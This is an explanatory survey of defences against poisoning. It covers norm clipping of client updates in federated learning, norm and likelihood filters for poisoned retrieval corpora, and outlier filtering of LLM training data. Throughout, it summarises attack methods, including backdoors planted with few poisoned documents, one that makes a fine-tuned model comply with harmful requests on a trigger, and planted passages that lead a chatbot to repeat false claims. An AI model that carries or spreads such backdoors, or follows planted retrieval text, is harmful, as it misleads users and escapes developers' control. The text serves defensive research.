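*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes voting as still the most popular way to get guarantees against poisoning. Its own framework trains models on random samples of the data and adds noise to the examples instead of clipping gradients. The simpler method of splitting the data into separate parts needs no norm bound, because an added example goes into only one part and can change only one vote, however extreme it is.

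## Norm bounds on client updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the training data stays with its owners. Phones can train a shared keyboard model this way without uploading what people type. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model, with weights w.
2. Each client trains a copy on its own data and ends up with new weights wᵢ.
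3. Each client sends back its update, Δᵢ = wᵢ − w.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to w.

An attacker who controls a client can train on poisoned data or skip training and send any update. In either case, the server can limit the update's length.

### Why early attackers sent long updates

Averaging dilutes a single client's influence. Suppose 100 clients take part in a round and the honest updates roughly cancel out. One attacker then has to send an update of length 100 to move the average by a distance of 1. If the server scales down any update longer than 1 to length 1, the attacker can move the average by at most 0.01.

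*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack of this kind called model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model with weights X and sends γ(X − w), where γ is large enough to make up for the averaging, so the new shared model is approximately X. The attack works best late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out.

They tested it with γ = 100 on two tasks. In one, an image classifier learned to label cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. In the other, a model trained on Reddit posts learned to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". One malicious client in one round raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest clients kept training. Without the scaling, one malicious client in one round failed to plant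 a backdoor.

The length of the malicious update depended on how common the words were. With γ = 80, the pasta sentence needed an update of length 53. Ending the trigger with the rarer word "tastes" reduced this to 27, while changing the target to the rarer word "palatable" increased it to 90. An attacker who can choose any trigger can therefore pick one that needs a shorter update.

### Clipping updates that the server can't read

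Norm clipping replaces each update with

Δᵢ / max(1, ‖Δᵢ‖/M)

where M is the norm bound. This is the rule that DP-SGD applies to single examples, applied here to everything a client learned in a round.

Norm bounds suit federated learning because the server often can't look at individual updates. An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum. Most outlier filters need to compare updates with one another, which takes a lot of computation under encryption, whereas a norm bound applies to each update separately. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) built a system in which each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its encrypted update is within the bound. The server checks the proof without learning the update, and drops the client's contribution if the proof fails.

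Bagdasaryan's team had already tested clipping with added noise and judged it a weak defence. With 1,000 clients in a round, the attack still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of them. A norm bound of 15 stopped the attack for five of their ten trigger sentences, but the bounds and noise levels that stopped it altogether also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

### A bound that seemed to be enough

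Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They used EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each, and treated each person as a client. Thirty clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s, usually about 300 images from 30 writers, as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan's team, Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

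The attacker knew the bound M. During training, they repeatedly pulled their model back to within M/30 of the shared one, then multiplied the difference by 30, so the update stayed within M. With one attacker in every round, or 3.3% of clients, a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task, but bounds of 5 and 10 did not stop it. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged.

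With a bound of 5, adding a small amount of random noise to the weights also weakened the backdoor, with little effect on main-task performance. The noise was too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, and Sun and colleagues had no rule for choosing either the noise or the bound.

The attack was also less effective when the attacker controlled less than 1% of clients, and when it targeted the handwriting of more people.

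A bound of 3 still lets one attacker among 30 clients move the average by 0.1 in every round. Over 100 rounds in the same direction, this would move the model by 10 if honest clients didn't pull it back, so the defence relies partly on them undoing the damage between attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better.

### Backdoors that honest clients don't correct

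In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested what they call edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. They trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, using photographs that don't appear in CIFAR-10. They also trained a digit classifier to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and a sentiment classifier to label favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

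The attacks got past norm clipping even when the attacker took part in only one round in ten. Ordinary training on a mixture of clean and mislabelled examples was enough, without tampering with the update, because each round left a little of the backdoor in the model and nobody else's data removed it. Across the tasks, controlling 0.5% to 1% of clients was sufficient if training ran long enough.

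To test this explanation, the researchers gave some of the unusual images to honest clients with the correct labels. The attack weakened as honest clients had more of these images, but it was still fairly strong when they had half.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights. Suppose someone could fool a trained network on k inputs by altering each by a vector of length at most ε. Under certain conditions, some change of at most ε√k/ρ to one layer's weights fools the network on the unaltered inputs and leaves its output on all the clean examples as it was. Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations, and it is small when some examples produce nearly the same activations. The result suggests that a harmful update can be small, but the proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples,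 which is hard to satisfy for a large dataset.

Stricter defences can exclude honest clients with unusual data, because their updates can resemble an attacker's. Krum, which accepts only the update closest to its neighbours, blocked the version of the attack that used ordinary training, but it also never accepted an update from the ten honest clients who had correctly labelled Southwest planes. In a further test, it excluded an honest client with 588 extra photographs of another airline's planes, and the shared model then did poorly on those planes.

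### Planning for later rounds

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, developed the kind of planning that Sun's team had anticipated. Earlier attackers chose the update that worked best at once, and honest clients then overwrote much of it. Wen's attacker simulates the next k rounds, using their own data to imitate the honest clients, and chooses the update that minimizes

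Σ (backdoor loss of θᵢ + ordinary loss of θᵢ), for i = 1 to k

where θᵢ is the shared model after i rounds. The attacker then favours changes that later training is unlikely to undo. On CIFAR-10, k was 9.

In the main test, ten clients took part in each of 2,000 rounds. The attacker controlled one of them in 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500, so 100 of the 20,000 updates were malicious, and all 100 stayed within the norm bound. In one run, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for the older attack. Over five runs in which clients had different mixtures of images, average backdoor accuracy after the last malicious update was 74%, compared with 48% for the older attack. The gain was also large for word prediction (31% against 11%) but small for sentiment analysis (30% against 27%).

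The image test had only 100 clients, so an ordinary client would take part in about 50 of the first 500 rounds on average. The attacker's 100 rounds correspond to controlling two clients, or 2% of the total. In a system with millions of phones, controlling 2% of them would be a very large operation.

Wen and colleagues conclude that servers still need norm bounds, because without them an attacker could replace the model, but also need other defences. Krum and median aggregation stopped their attack, which they had designed specifically to beat norm bounds.

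### Common targets and rare ones

Lycklama and colleagues tried to explain why some researchers had found norm bounds effective and others hadn't. They compared backdoors on prototypical inputs, which are common in honest clients' data, with backdoors on inputs from the tail of the distribution, which are rare. For the digits, the common target was any 7 and the rare one was a European-style 7. For CIFAR-10, the common target was green cars and the rare one was Southwest planes.

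An attacker who controlled one client in one round could plant a backdoor by multiplying the client's update by 30 for the digits or by 100 for CIFAR-10. Norm bounds of 4 for the digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped this for common targets, even when the attacker used one of three methods designed for bounded updates, including Wen's. Single-round attacks on rare targets also failed under a norm bound.

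When the attacker had a client in every round, norm bounds stopped the backdoor on common targets but not on rare ones. Without a bound, the backdoor on common targets reached more than 95% accuracy on the digits and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. Bounds of 1 and 5 kept it below 10% throughout, with hardly any loss on the main task. Under these bounds, the backdoor on rare targets still reached 50% accuracy after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. In fewer than 100 rounds, the model also learned to assign the attacker's label to images of pure random noise.

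The researchers then added a small pixel pattern to the common targets. This raised the backdoor's accuracy by more than 85 points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10, because no honest client had images with that pattern. An attacker who can put a trigger on the input can therefore turn any common image into a rare one, which makes the distinction less reassuring than it first seems. This also helps explain Wen's results on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor used a pixel pattern.

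Lycklama and colleagues attribute the success on rare inputs to memorization. A model has to learn from a few unusual examples to handle unusual cases, and a bound tight enough to prevent this would also stop it from learning from honest clients with rare data.

### Choosing the bound

A bound that is too loose lets an attacker scale up malicious updates. In Lycklama's tests, this happened at 10 for the digits and 30 for CIFAR-10. A bound that is too tight slows training, as it did at 0.1 and 1, because honest clients have to shorten their updates heavily. The right value depends on the model, the training settings and the data. Honest updates also tend to shrink during training, so a bound that fits at the start gives the attacker increasing freedom later.

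Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting the bound in each round to r times the median length of the clients' updates, because an attacker can't control the median without controlling half of the clients. They found that r = 1.5 stopped the attacks on common targets without slowing training. The resulting bounds ranged from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits, the latter far below the fixed bound of 3 that had been enough for Sun's team.

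They advise against using the median itself as the bound, since half of all updates would exceed it and training would slow drastically. Some later tests use the median anyway, including the comparison in *SABRE-FL* (2025). Such choices make results hard to compare across papers, and *BackFed* (2025) tries to fix this with a standard set of tests.

### How many clients an attacker can control

A norm bound limits each client's update, so an attacker who controls more clients can do more. With r = 1.5, the backdoor on common digits had almost no success when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of the clients in each round, but worked more than half the time at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor had little success when the attacker controlled up to 5% of the clients, and its success rate passed 50% when the attacker controlled half of them. With half of the clients, the attacker could do nearly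 as well by training normally on poisoned data as by tampering with updates.

*DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarly sharp difference. Under norm clipping, model replacement succeeded 98% of the time when 20% of clients were attackers and 0.5% of the time when 1% were. A more recent attack, 3DFed, had almost identical results.

Whether a bound is enough therefore depends heavily on how many clients an attacker can control. Lycklama and colleagues think that attacks over many rounds are unlikely in large systems, because the server picks clients at random and the attacker would need more than 1% of them, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices. But *DarkFed* points out that an attacker can run fake clients on phone emulators instead of hijacking real phones. Its fake clients have no data for the task, so they learn the backdoor from unrelated pictures, and the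 attack works about as well as those that use real data. A norm bound doesn't stop fake clients from joining, so the server would need a way to check that each client is a real device.

### When honest clients' data differ

If honest clients have very different data, their updates also differ, and a defence may mistake some honest updates for attacks. In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested this in networks without a central server, where each client combines its own model with those of its neighbours. Three of the 20 clients were malicious. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on the worst-affected honest client under norm clipping and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several accepted updates. The images are from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs.

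| Attack and images | Clipping, similar data | Clipping, differing data | Multi-Krum, similar data | Multi-Krum, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, CIFAR-10 | 24.5% | 25.8% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Neurotoxin, signs | 35.7% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 77.3% |
| A3FL, CIFAR-10 | 23.5% | 38.8% | 37.0% | 77.6% |
| A3FL, signs | 58.2% | 52.7% | 4.9% | 85.1% |
| IBA, CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 84.0% | 77.5% | 79.3% |
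| IBA, signs | 80.6% | 74.6% | 4.6% | 84.1% |

Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, while A3FL and IBA also optimize the trigger. Averaged over the six rows, the attack success rate under clipping was 50% when clients had similar data and 51% when their data differed. Under Multi-Krum, it rose from 24% to 71%. This is probably because clipping depends only on the length of each update, whereas Multi-Krum relies on honest updates being close together.

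Clipping also did less harm to honest clients than Multi-Krum. When clients held differing CIFAR-10 data, the lowest accuracy of any honest client was between 78% and 79% under clipping and between 71% and 75% under Multi-Krum. But clipping was still a weak defence, because it failed half the time whatever the data, and the clipped models did badly against IBA in every setting.

These networks are harder to defend than those with a server, because each client sees only its neighbours' models. Bouchiha and colleagues also ran one comparison with a central server, using the Neurotoxin attack on data from phone motion sensors. Multi-Krum and two other defences held the attack's success rate to about 16–21%. Norm clipping and two further defences failed to remove the backdoor before the test ended, with success rates of up to 84%.

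### What a bound needs beside it

The 2023 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* describes simply scaling up an update as too naive to succeed against the many defences that clip. In a test on network intrusion detection in *PVBRF-ID* (2026), an attacker lost nothing by giving up scaling. When a backdoor update was scaled up threefold, clipping cut its success rate from 87% to 5%, but an unscaled backdoor succeeded 99% of the time with clipping alone, and also with noise alone.

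Combining the two worked much better. The researchers clipped each update, added noise and also clipped the combined update. As they increased the noise, the backdoor's success rate fell to 41%, 15% and 9%. The model's macro-F1 on ordinary traffic, which weights all classes equally, fell from 0.708 without the defence to 0.689, 0.680 and 0.615. The middle setting looks like a reasonable compromise, although about one in seven attacks carrying the trigger still passed as normal traffic.

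In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why a norm bound needs to be combined with a second defence, using δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Norm bounds and outlier filters work when δ is large. Fine-tuning the shared model on a small clean dataset works when δ is small, because a weak backdoor disappears before the model's other abilities suffer. Either defence alone leaves the attacker a range of δ in which to work, but combining them limits the attacker to values of δ that neither covers, if any exist.

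Fenaux and colleagues tested each defence against an attacker who knows the defence and sees all the honest updates before sending their own. An attacker facing a norm bound needs far less information, because they only have to rescale the malicious update to exactly the permitted length. One such client among 20 gave a backdoor success rate of 90% on CIFAR-10, while the model's ordinary accuracy was 88%. The researchers report that this attack worked at every bound loose enough for the model to learn properly. Fine-tuning alone also failed against a single attacker, who scaled up the update until the backdoor was too strong to remove.

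Their three best combinations withstood every attack tested, even when 8 of the 20 clients were malicious. All three used fine-tuning. One paired it with FLAME, which groups updates by direction, clips them to the median length and adds noise. The other two paired it with Krum or a similar outlier filter. For fine-tuning, the server needed about 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than the average client held. The outlier filters have to compare clients' updates, so a server that uses secure aggregation can't simply add them to a norm bound.

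## Embedding norms in poisoned search corpora

An attacker can also poison a system without touching its training, by planting documents in the collection it searches. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection before they answer and draw on the passages it returns. If the collection includes a public wiki or forum, almost anyone can add to it. In one common kind of search, the length of a passage's vector matters in much the same way as the length of a client's update in federated learning. Clipping the length of passage vectors works very well against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

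### Why a long vector scores well

In dense retrieval, a neural network turns every query and every passage into a vector, known as an embedding. The search returns the k passages whose embeddings have the largest dot product (another name for the inner product) with the query's embedding. If q is the query's embedding, p the passage's and θ the angle between them, the dot product is

‖q‖ × ‖p‖ × cos θ

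The norm of the query embedding is the same for every passage, so the ranking depends on ‖p‖ cos θ, where p is the passage embedding and θ is the angle between it and the query embedding. A passage can rank highly because its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the query's, or because its embedding has a large norm.

Three queries on unrelated subjects might have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A genuine passage on the first subject might have the embedding (1.6, 0.4, 0.4), which has length 1.7. It scores 1.6 on the first query and 0.4 on the others. A planted passage at (3, 3, 3), with length 5.2, scores 3 on all three queries and ranks above the genuine passage on each subject.

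If the planted passage's length were also 1.7, it could score at most 0.98 on all three queries at once, below the 1.6 it has to beat. To beat 1.6 on all three, it has to be longer than 2.8, and to do so on 100 unrelated queries, it has to be longer than 16. An attacker therefore needs a long vector to make one passage come up for many different queries, but can target a single query by matching its direction instead.

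Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, which leaves only cos θ. The genuine passage now scores 0.94 on its own query and the planted one 0.58. Scaling every embedding to length 1 has the same effect, and some recent work on defences, such as *ProGRank* (2026), assumes a retriever that does this. All the norms are then equal, so a norm filter can't distinguish planted passages from genuine ones.

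### Clipping the embeddings

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed passages to score highly against a broad set of queries and planted them among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They then tested the search on 3,452 queries that the attacker had not seen. The attack counted as successful on a query if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. Against the Contriever retriever, a single planted passage succeeded on 84% of queries, and fifty passages, about 0.002% of the collection, succeeded on 99.4%.

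The planted passages had far longer embeddings than the Wikipedia passages. Zhong and colleagues give the reason described above, that no passage can have a small angle to a wide range of queries, so the attacker has to rely on length. They then clipped every passage's embedding to a maximum length.

| Maximum length | Attack success | Correct passage in top 20, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.4% | 56.7% |
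| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.0% | 49.8% |

A limit of 1.75 almost eliminated the attack and cost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Switching to cosine similarity cost about twice as much, presumably because the lengths of genuine passages carry some useful information. Oddly, accuracy was lower at the looser limits of 2.00 and 2.25, which should alter fewer genuine passages, so small differences between the rows may not mean much. (The formula printed in the paper has its fraction upside down and would lengthen any embedding that exceeds the limit.)

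This defence measures length from zero, a fixed point, so an attacker can't shift the reference by adding more poison, as they could with several earlier filters. However, the planted passages in this test appear to be the ones designed for the unclipped system, so the test doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by designing passages for the length limit or for cosine similarity.

Zhong's team also found that the planted passages were easy to recognize from their wording, because they were strings of mostly unrelated words. GPT-2, a small language model, can calculate how probable a passage is, and its average score per token separated planted from genuine passages almost perfectly. The researchers warned that future attackers might produce more natural text.

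### A gap that depends on the retriever

Contriever was an unusually easy target. In the same study, 50 planted passages succeeded on only 19% to 34% of queries to three retrievers trained on labelled questions and answers. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed these results and compared norms on two retrievers. They tested on a collection of 8,674 arguments and assumed the attacker had no sample of users' queries.

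With Contriever, the planted passages had an average embedding norm of 8.51, about five times the genuine passages' average of 1.69. With Dragon+, a more recent retriever, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, a difference of only 8%. Scaling Dragon+'s planted embeddings down to the genuine average norm would lower their scores by just 7%. Whether a filter could separate them from genuine ones depends on how much the genuine norms vary, which can't be determined from the averages.

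Li and colleagues think the small gap helps explain why this attack had little effect on Dragon+, whereas on Contriever it succeeded on more than 80% of queries with 0.01% of the collection poisoned. They call this an intuition, and comparing two retrievers can't establish much more. An attacker who did have sample queries could still attack Dragon+ effectively.

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) ran a larger comparison, testing a stronger attack on nine retrievers and a collection of 8.8 million passages. The attacker wanted a message to come up for queries about a single topic, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, in one setting and for queries on any subject in the other. The table shows the share of unseen queries for which a planted passage reached the top ten.

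| Retriever | Similarity | One topic, 10 planted passages | Any topic, 100 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% |
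| aMPNet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that retrievers using the dot product are more vulnerable, and they found that the attack succeeded more often on retrievers where planted passages had longer embeddings. But the two versions of Contriever account for much of this pattern. Without them, the average success rate on one topic is 58% for the dot product and 52% for cosine similarity. The two MPNet retrievers make a better comparison because they share an underlying design, and the one that uses the dot product was twice as vulnerable. They also differ in training, however, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

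The difference between the last two columns fits the geometry. An attacker who could control only the direction of an embedding could still reach many queries on one topic, because their embeddings lie fairly close together. Reaching queries on every subject was much harder, and the attack succeeded on more than a fifth of queries only against Contriever and Contriever-MS.

Some cosine retrievers are easier to attack than others because their embeddings fall within a narrow range of directions. If two typical queries have a cosine similarity of c, a vector pointing along the average of many queries has a similarity of about √c with each of them. When c is 0.7, that similarity is 0.84, so one passage can be fairly close to all of them. When c is 0.05, it is only 0.22. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that E5's embeddings were much more tightly clustered than MiniLM's, and that E5 was easier to attack.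 These attacks don't use vectors of unusual length, so Zhong's 0.0% for cosine similarity probably overstates how much protection cosine similarity offers.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried their attack on a working chat application that uses MiniLM, with the Harry Potter books as its collection. After they planted ten passages, at least one reached the language model for 13 of 20 questions about Harry's character. The model's answers turned negative about him for 7 of the 20, compared with none before.

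### Planted passages of ordinary length

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a norm filter on Contriever-MS, which they chose because it performs well when there is no attack. The filter deleted every passage whose embedding had a larger norm than that of any genuine passage, so it had no false positives. It caught the passages from the ordinary attack, which had succeeded on 99.9% of queries without the filter. When the attacker took the filter into account, the planted passages had smaller norms and succeeded on 9.6% of queries after filtering.

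That result is fairly favourable to norm bounds. The attack's success fell by nine tenths, even though the attacker knew about the filter and the filter allowed norms up to the largest of any genuine passage. Success dropped sharply once the norms of planted passages were down to about that limit. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that a better attack could improve on 9.6%, but they also describe a trade-off between norm and success, as would be expected when passages are ranked by dot product.

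The filter based on text likelihood did worse. It caught the ordinary attack on E5, but attackers who accounted for it kept most of their success. Awkward wording was a by-product of the attack, so the attacker could give it up cheaply, whereas length was part of what made the passages score well. (The two filters were on different retrievers, so the comparison is a rough one.)

An embedding's norm matters less if the attacker can also influence the retriever. In *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker poisons some of the retriever's training data as well as the collection. The retriever then works normally for most queries but favours the planted passages when a query contains grammatical mistakes. The attacker planted 10,000 passages among 21 million, or 0.048%. On one set of questions, a planted passage reached the top five results for 1.5% of correctly written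 queries and 52% of those with mistakes. On four other sets, it did so for 9% to 42% of queries with mistakes.

The planted passages had norms that were hard to distinguish from those of ordinary Wikipedia passages, and GPT-2 found them about as probable. They were mostly normal text, and the retriever's training had already supplied the association that the attacker needed, so there was no need for an extreme vector. (The description of the test leaves some doubt about whether the norms came from the retriever or from GPT-2. If they came from GPT-2, they say little about a filter on the retriever's own embeddings.)

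Paraphrasing the queries worked better than filtering the passages. In a smaller test, having a chatbot paraphrase each query reduced the attack's success in the top five from 6.6% to 0.1%. Long and colleagues point out that a defender would have to think of this in advance, and that paraphrasing may change a query's meaning.

### Popular documents and niche ones

The long vectors made one passage come up for many queries, and a defender using cosine similarity can still measure that effect. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, tested a filter that does this before a document enters the collection. The defender keeps a list of test queries, counts how many would return the new document in their top ten, and quarantines the document if the count is too high.

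The collection had 100,000 documents and 5,571 test queries, and each document appeared in the results for an average of about 0.5 queries. The filter's threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary documents, was about four queries. In the main tests, the filter caught all the planted documents designed to appear for many queries. It wrongly flagged 1.1% of genuine overviews and definitions.

But it also flagged 862 of the 1,000 most frequently retrieved genuine documents. These 1,000 are only 1% of the collection, so a filter could remove most of the documents that users retrieve most often and still have an overall false positive rate of about 1%. Pathak and Sharma conclude that this score can't distinguish a naturally popular document from a planted one, and that someone would have to check where the flagged documents came from.

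The same document could also stand out in one collection and look routine in another. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) considers a filter that looks for rare words and notes that "bypass", "injection" and "exfiltration" are rare in general collections but common in technical ones about security.

Pathak and Sharma's follow-up paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), studies an attacker who plants several documents that each come up for few queries but together fill the results for one chosen query. Ten such documents took nearly all of the top ten places for that query, and the earlier filter almost always admitted them. When the researchers connected the search to a language model, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted questions. The documents in that test were fluent, and a filter based on text likelihood flagged none of them.

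The researchers then trained a detector on thousands of planted and legitimate batches of documents. They gave it every measurement they thought a filter could calculate before anyone searched for the documents, including how similar the documents in a batch were to one another and how close they were to the test queries. They measured its performance by the probability that it would rank a random planted batch as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

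The detector scored 1.00 at distinguishing attacks from ordinary uploads. It scored 0.46, no better than guessing, at distinguishing them from legitimate niche uploads in the same sparsely covered parts of the collection. At a threshold that flagged 1% of a mixed stream of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the niche uploads.

The detector had learned to recognize location. Planted documents had to lie away from the usual queries to get past the earlier filter, so an unusual location was a perfect sign of an attack until legitimate uploads shared it, which made it useless. Embeddings can show that documents are new and unusual, but not why someone added them. A hospital that adds its first papers on a rare disease may produce the same pattern as an attacker, with a group of similar documents in a part of the collection that held little before.

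Pathak and Sharma also give a general limit. For any filter that sees only the documents and the test queries,

share of attacks caught − false positive rate ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that planted and legitimate batches have any given property. If TV is 0.1, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of attacks. If the two kinds of batch have the same distribution, TV is zero and the filter can do no better than flag uploads at random. The limit applies equally to norm filters, outlier scores and learned detectors.

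How restrictive it is in practice depends on how often legitimate uploads resemble attacks, and the evidence on that is weaker. The researchers made their niche uploads by moving the embeddings of real documents on one topic to the kind of location that the attack uses. When they left documents on real niche topics in their natural locations, the detector separated them from the attack perfectly, even when the topics were poorly covered. The experiment therefore shows what happens if legitimate documents land where the attack does, but not how often they do. Flagging unusual locations might work well enough in a collection that rarely takes on new subjects.

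Waiting until people search gives the defender more information. Many different queries retrieve a legitimate new set of documents, whereas almost nothing except the targeted query retrieves the planted ones. A detector that used this difference and how recently the documents had arrived caught all the attacks on 300 targeted queries, with a false positive rate of 1%. Pathak and Sharma expect it to do worse when the targeted query is popular or the attacker submits fake queries. It also can't act until the planted documents are in the search results.

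Filtering the results of each search makes mistakes less harmful, because a wrongly flagged passage is left out of one answer but stays in the collection. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tests a filter that removes passages that receive an unusually large share of the language model's attention. The researchers would rather remove too many passages than too few, because losing a few genuine ones rarely changes the answer when most of the others are clean. But if planted documents fill all ten places, there are no clean passages to compare them with.

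## Filtering the training data of language models

Text that an attacker plants on a public website may end up in a search collection, as in the last section, or in a language model's training data. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses text from much of the public web. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with a far smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Outlier filters can work at either stage, but the defender must first decide what makes text unusual.

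### What counts as unusual text

One measure is how improbable a text looks to a language model. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A filter can remove every document whose perplexity is above some limit. This catches strings of unrelated words, but the attacks on search collections showed that an attacker can often switch to more natural wording and lose little by doing so. Some genuine text also has high perplexity, such as lists of part numbers or writing in a language that was rare in the model's training data.

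A defender can also compare how often each word appears in the new data and in a trusted reference set, then flag documents containing words that are far more common in the new data. An invented trigger word that appears in 250 documents would stand out in a dataset of 10,000, but probably not in one of a billion, where a great many surnames, product codes and misspellings also appear in about 250.

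The defender can also turn each document into an embedding and apply the outlier scores used for images, such as the distance to the nearest neighbours or the projection onto the direction of greatest variance. But an embedding summarizes a whole document, so a short trigger in a long text may barely change it.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption an attacker would need an unrealistic amount of poisoned text to compromise the largest ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

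The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each setting three times, which produced 72 models.

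They counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

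Souly and colleagues got similar results when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they put more poison into each training batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

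In fine-tuning, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

This differs from averaging, where more clean data always dilutes the poison. The likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Backdoors on rare inputs lasted in federated learning for much the same reason. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. However, when they kept training the German-switching model on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

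The study tested only simple behaviours, and a more complex behaviour might take more poisoned data. It also did not check whether backdoors from its pretraining runs would survive the fine-tuning that developers do before release.

Souly's team didn't test any filters either. The gibberish in their main experiment should be easy to catch, because each poisoned document contained hundreds of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000. On average, a model with the same vocabulary can't achieve a perplexity below about 200,000 on such a passage. But the poison in the fine-tuning tests consisted of readable questions and answers, which would be much harder for a likelihood filter to detect. A defender might catch those by looking for harmful content instead.

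### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose 250 documents in a corpus of a billion are poisoned. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% flags ten million clean documents. Even if it catches every poisoned one, only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned, so nobody can check them by hand. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be 0.000025%.

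The developer could delete all ten million outliers without reading them. Losing a random 1% of a corpus would probably do little harm, but an outlier filter deletes the oddest 1%, which may include much of the text in rare languages or on specialist subjects. The developer also wouldn't learn whether there had been an attack.

Blind deletion can still force an attacker to plant more documents. A filter that catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which weren't enough in Souly's tests. To have 250 left, the attacker would have to plant 625, or 25,000 if the filter catches 99%. Someone who controls a few web pages may be unable to plant that many, but someone who can generate pages automatically could.

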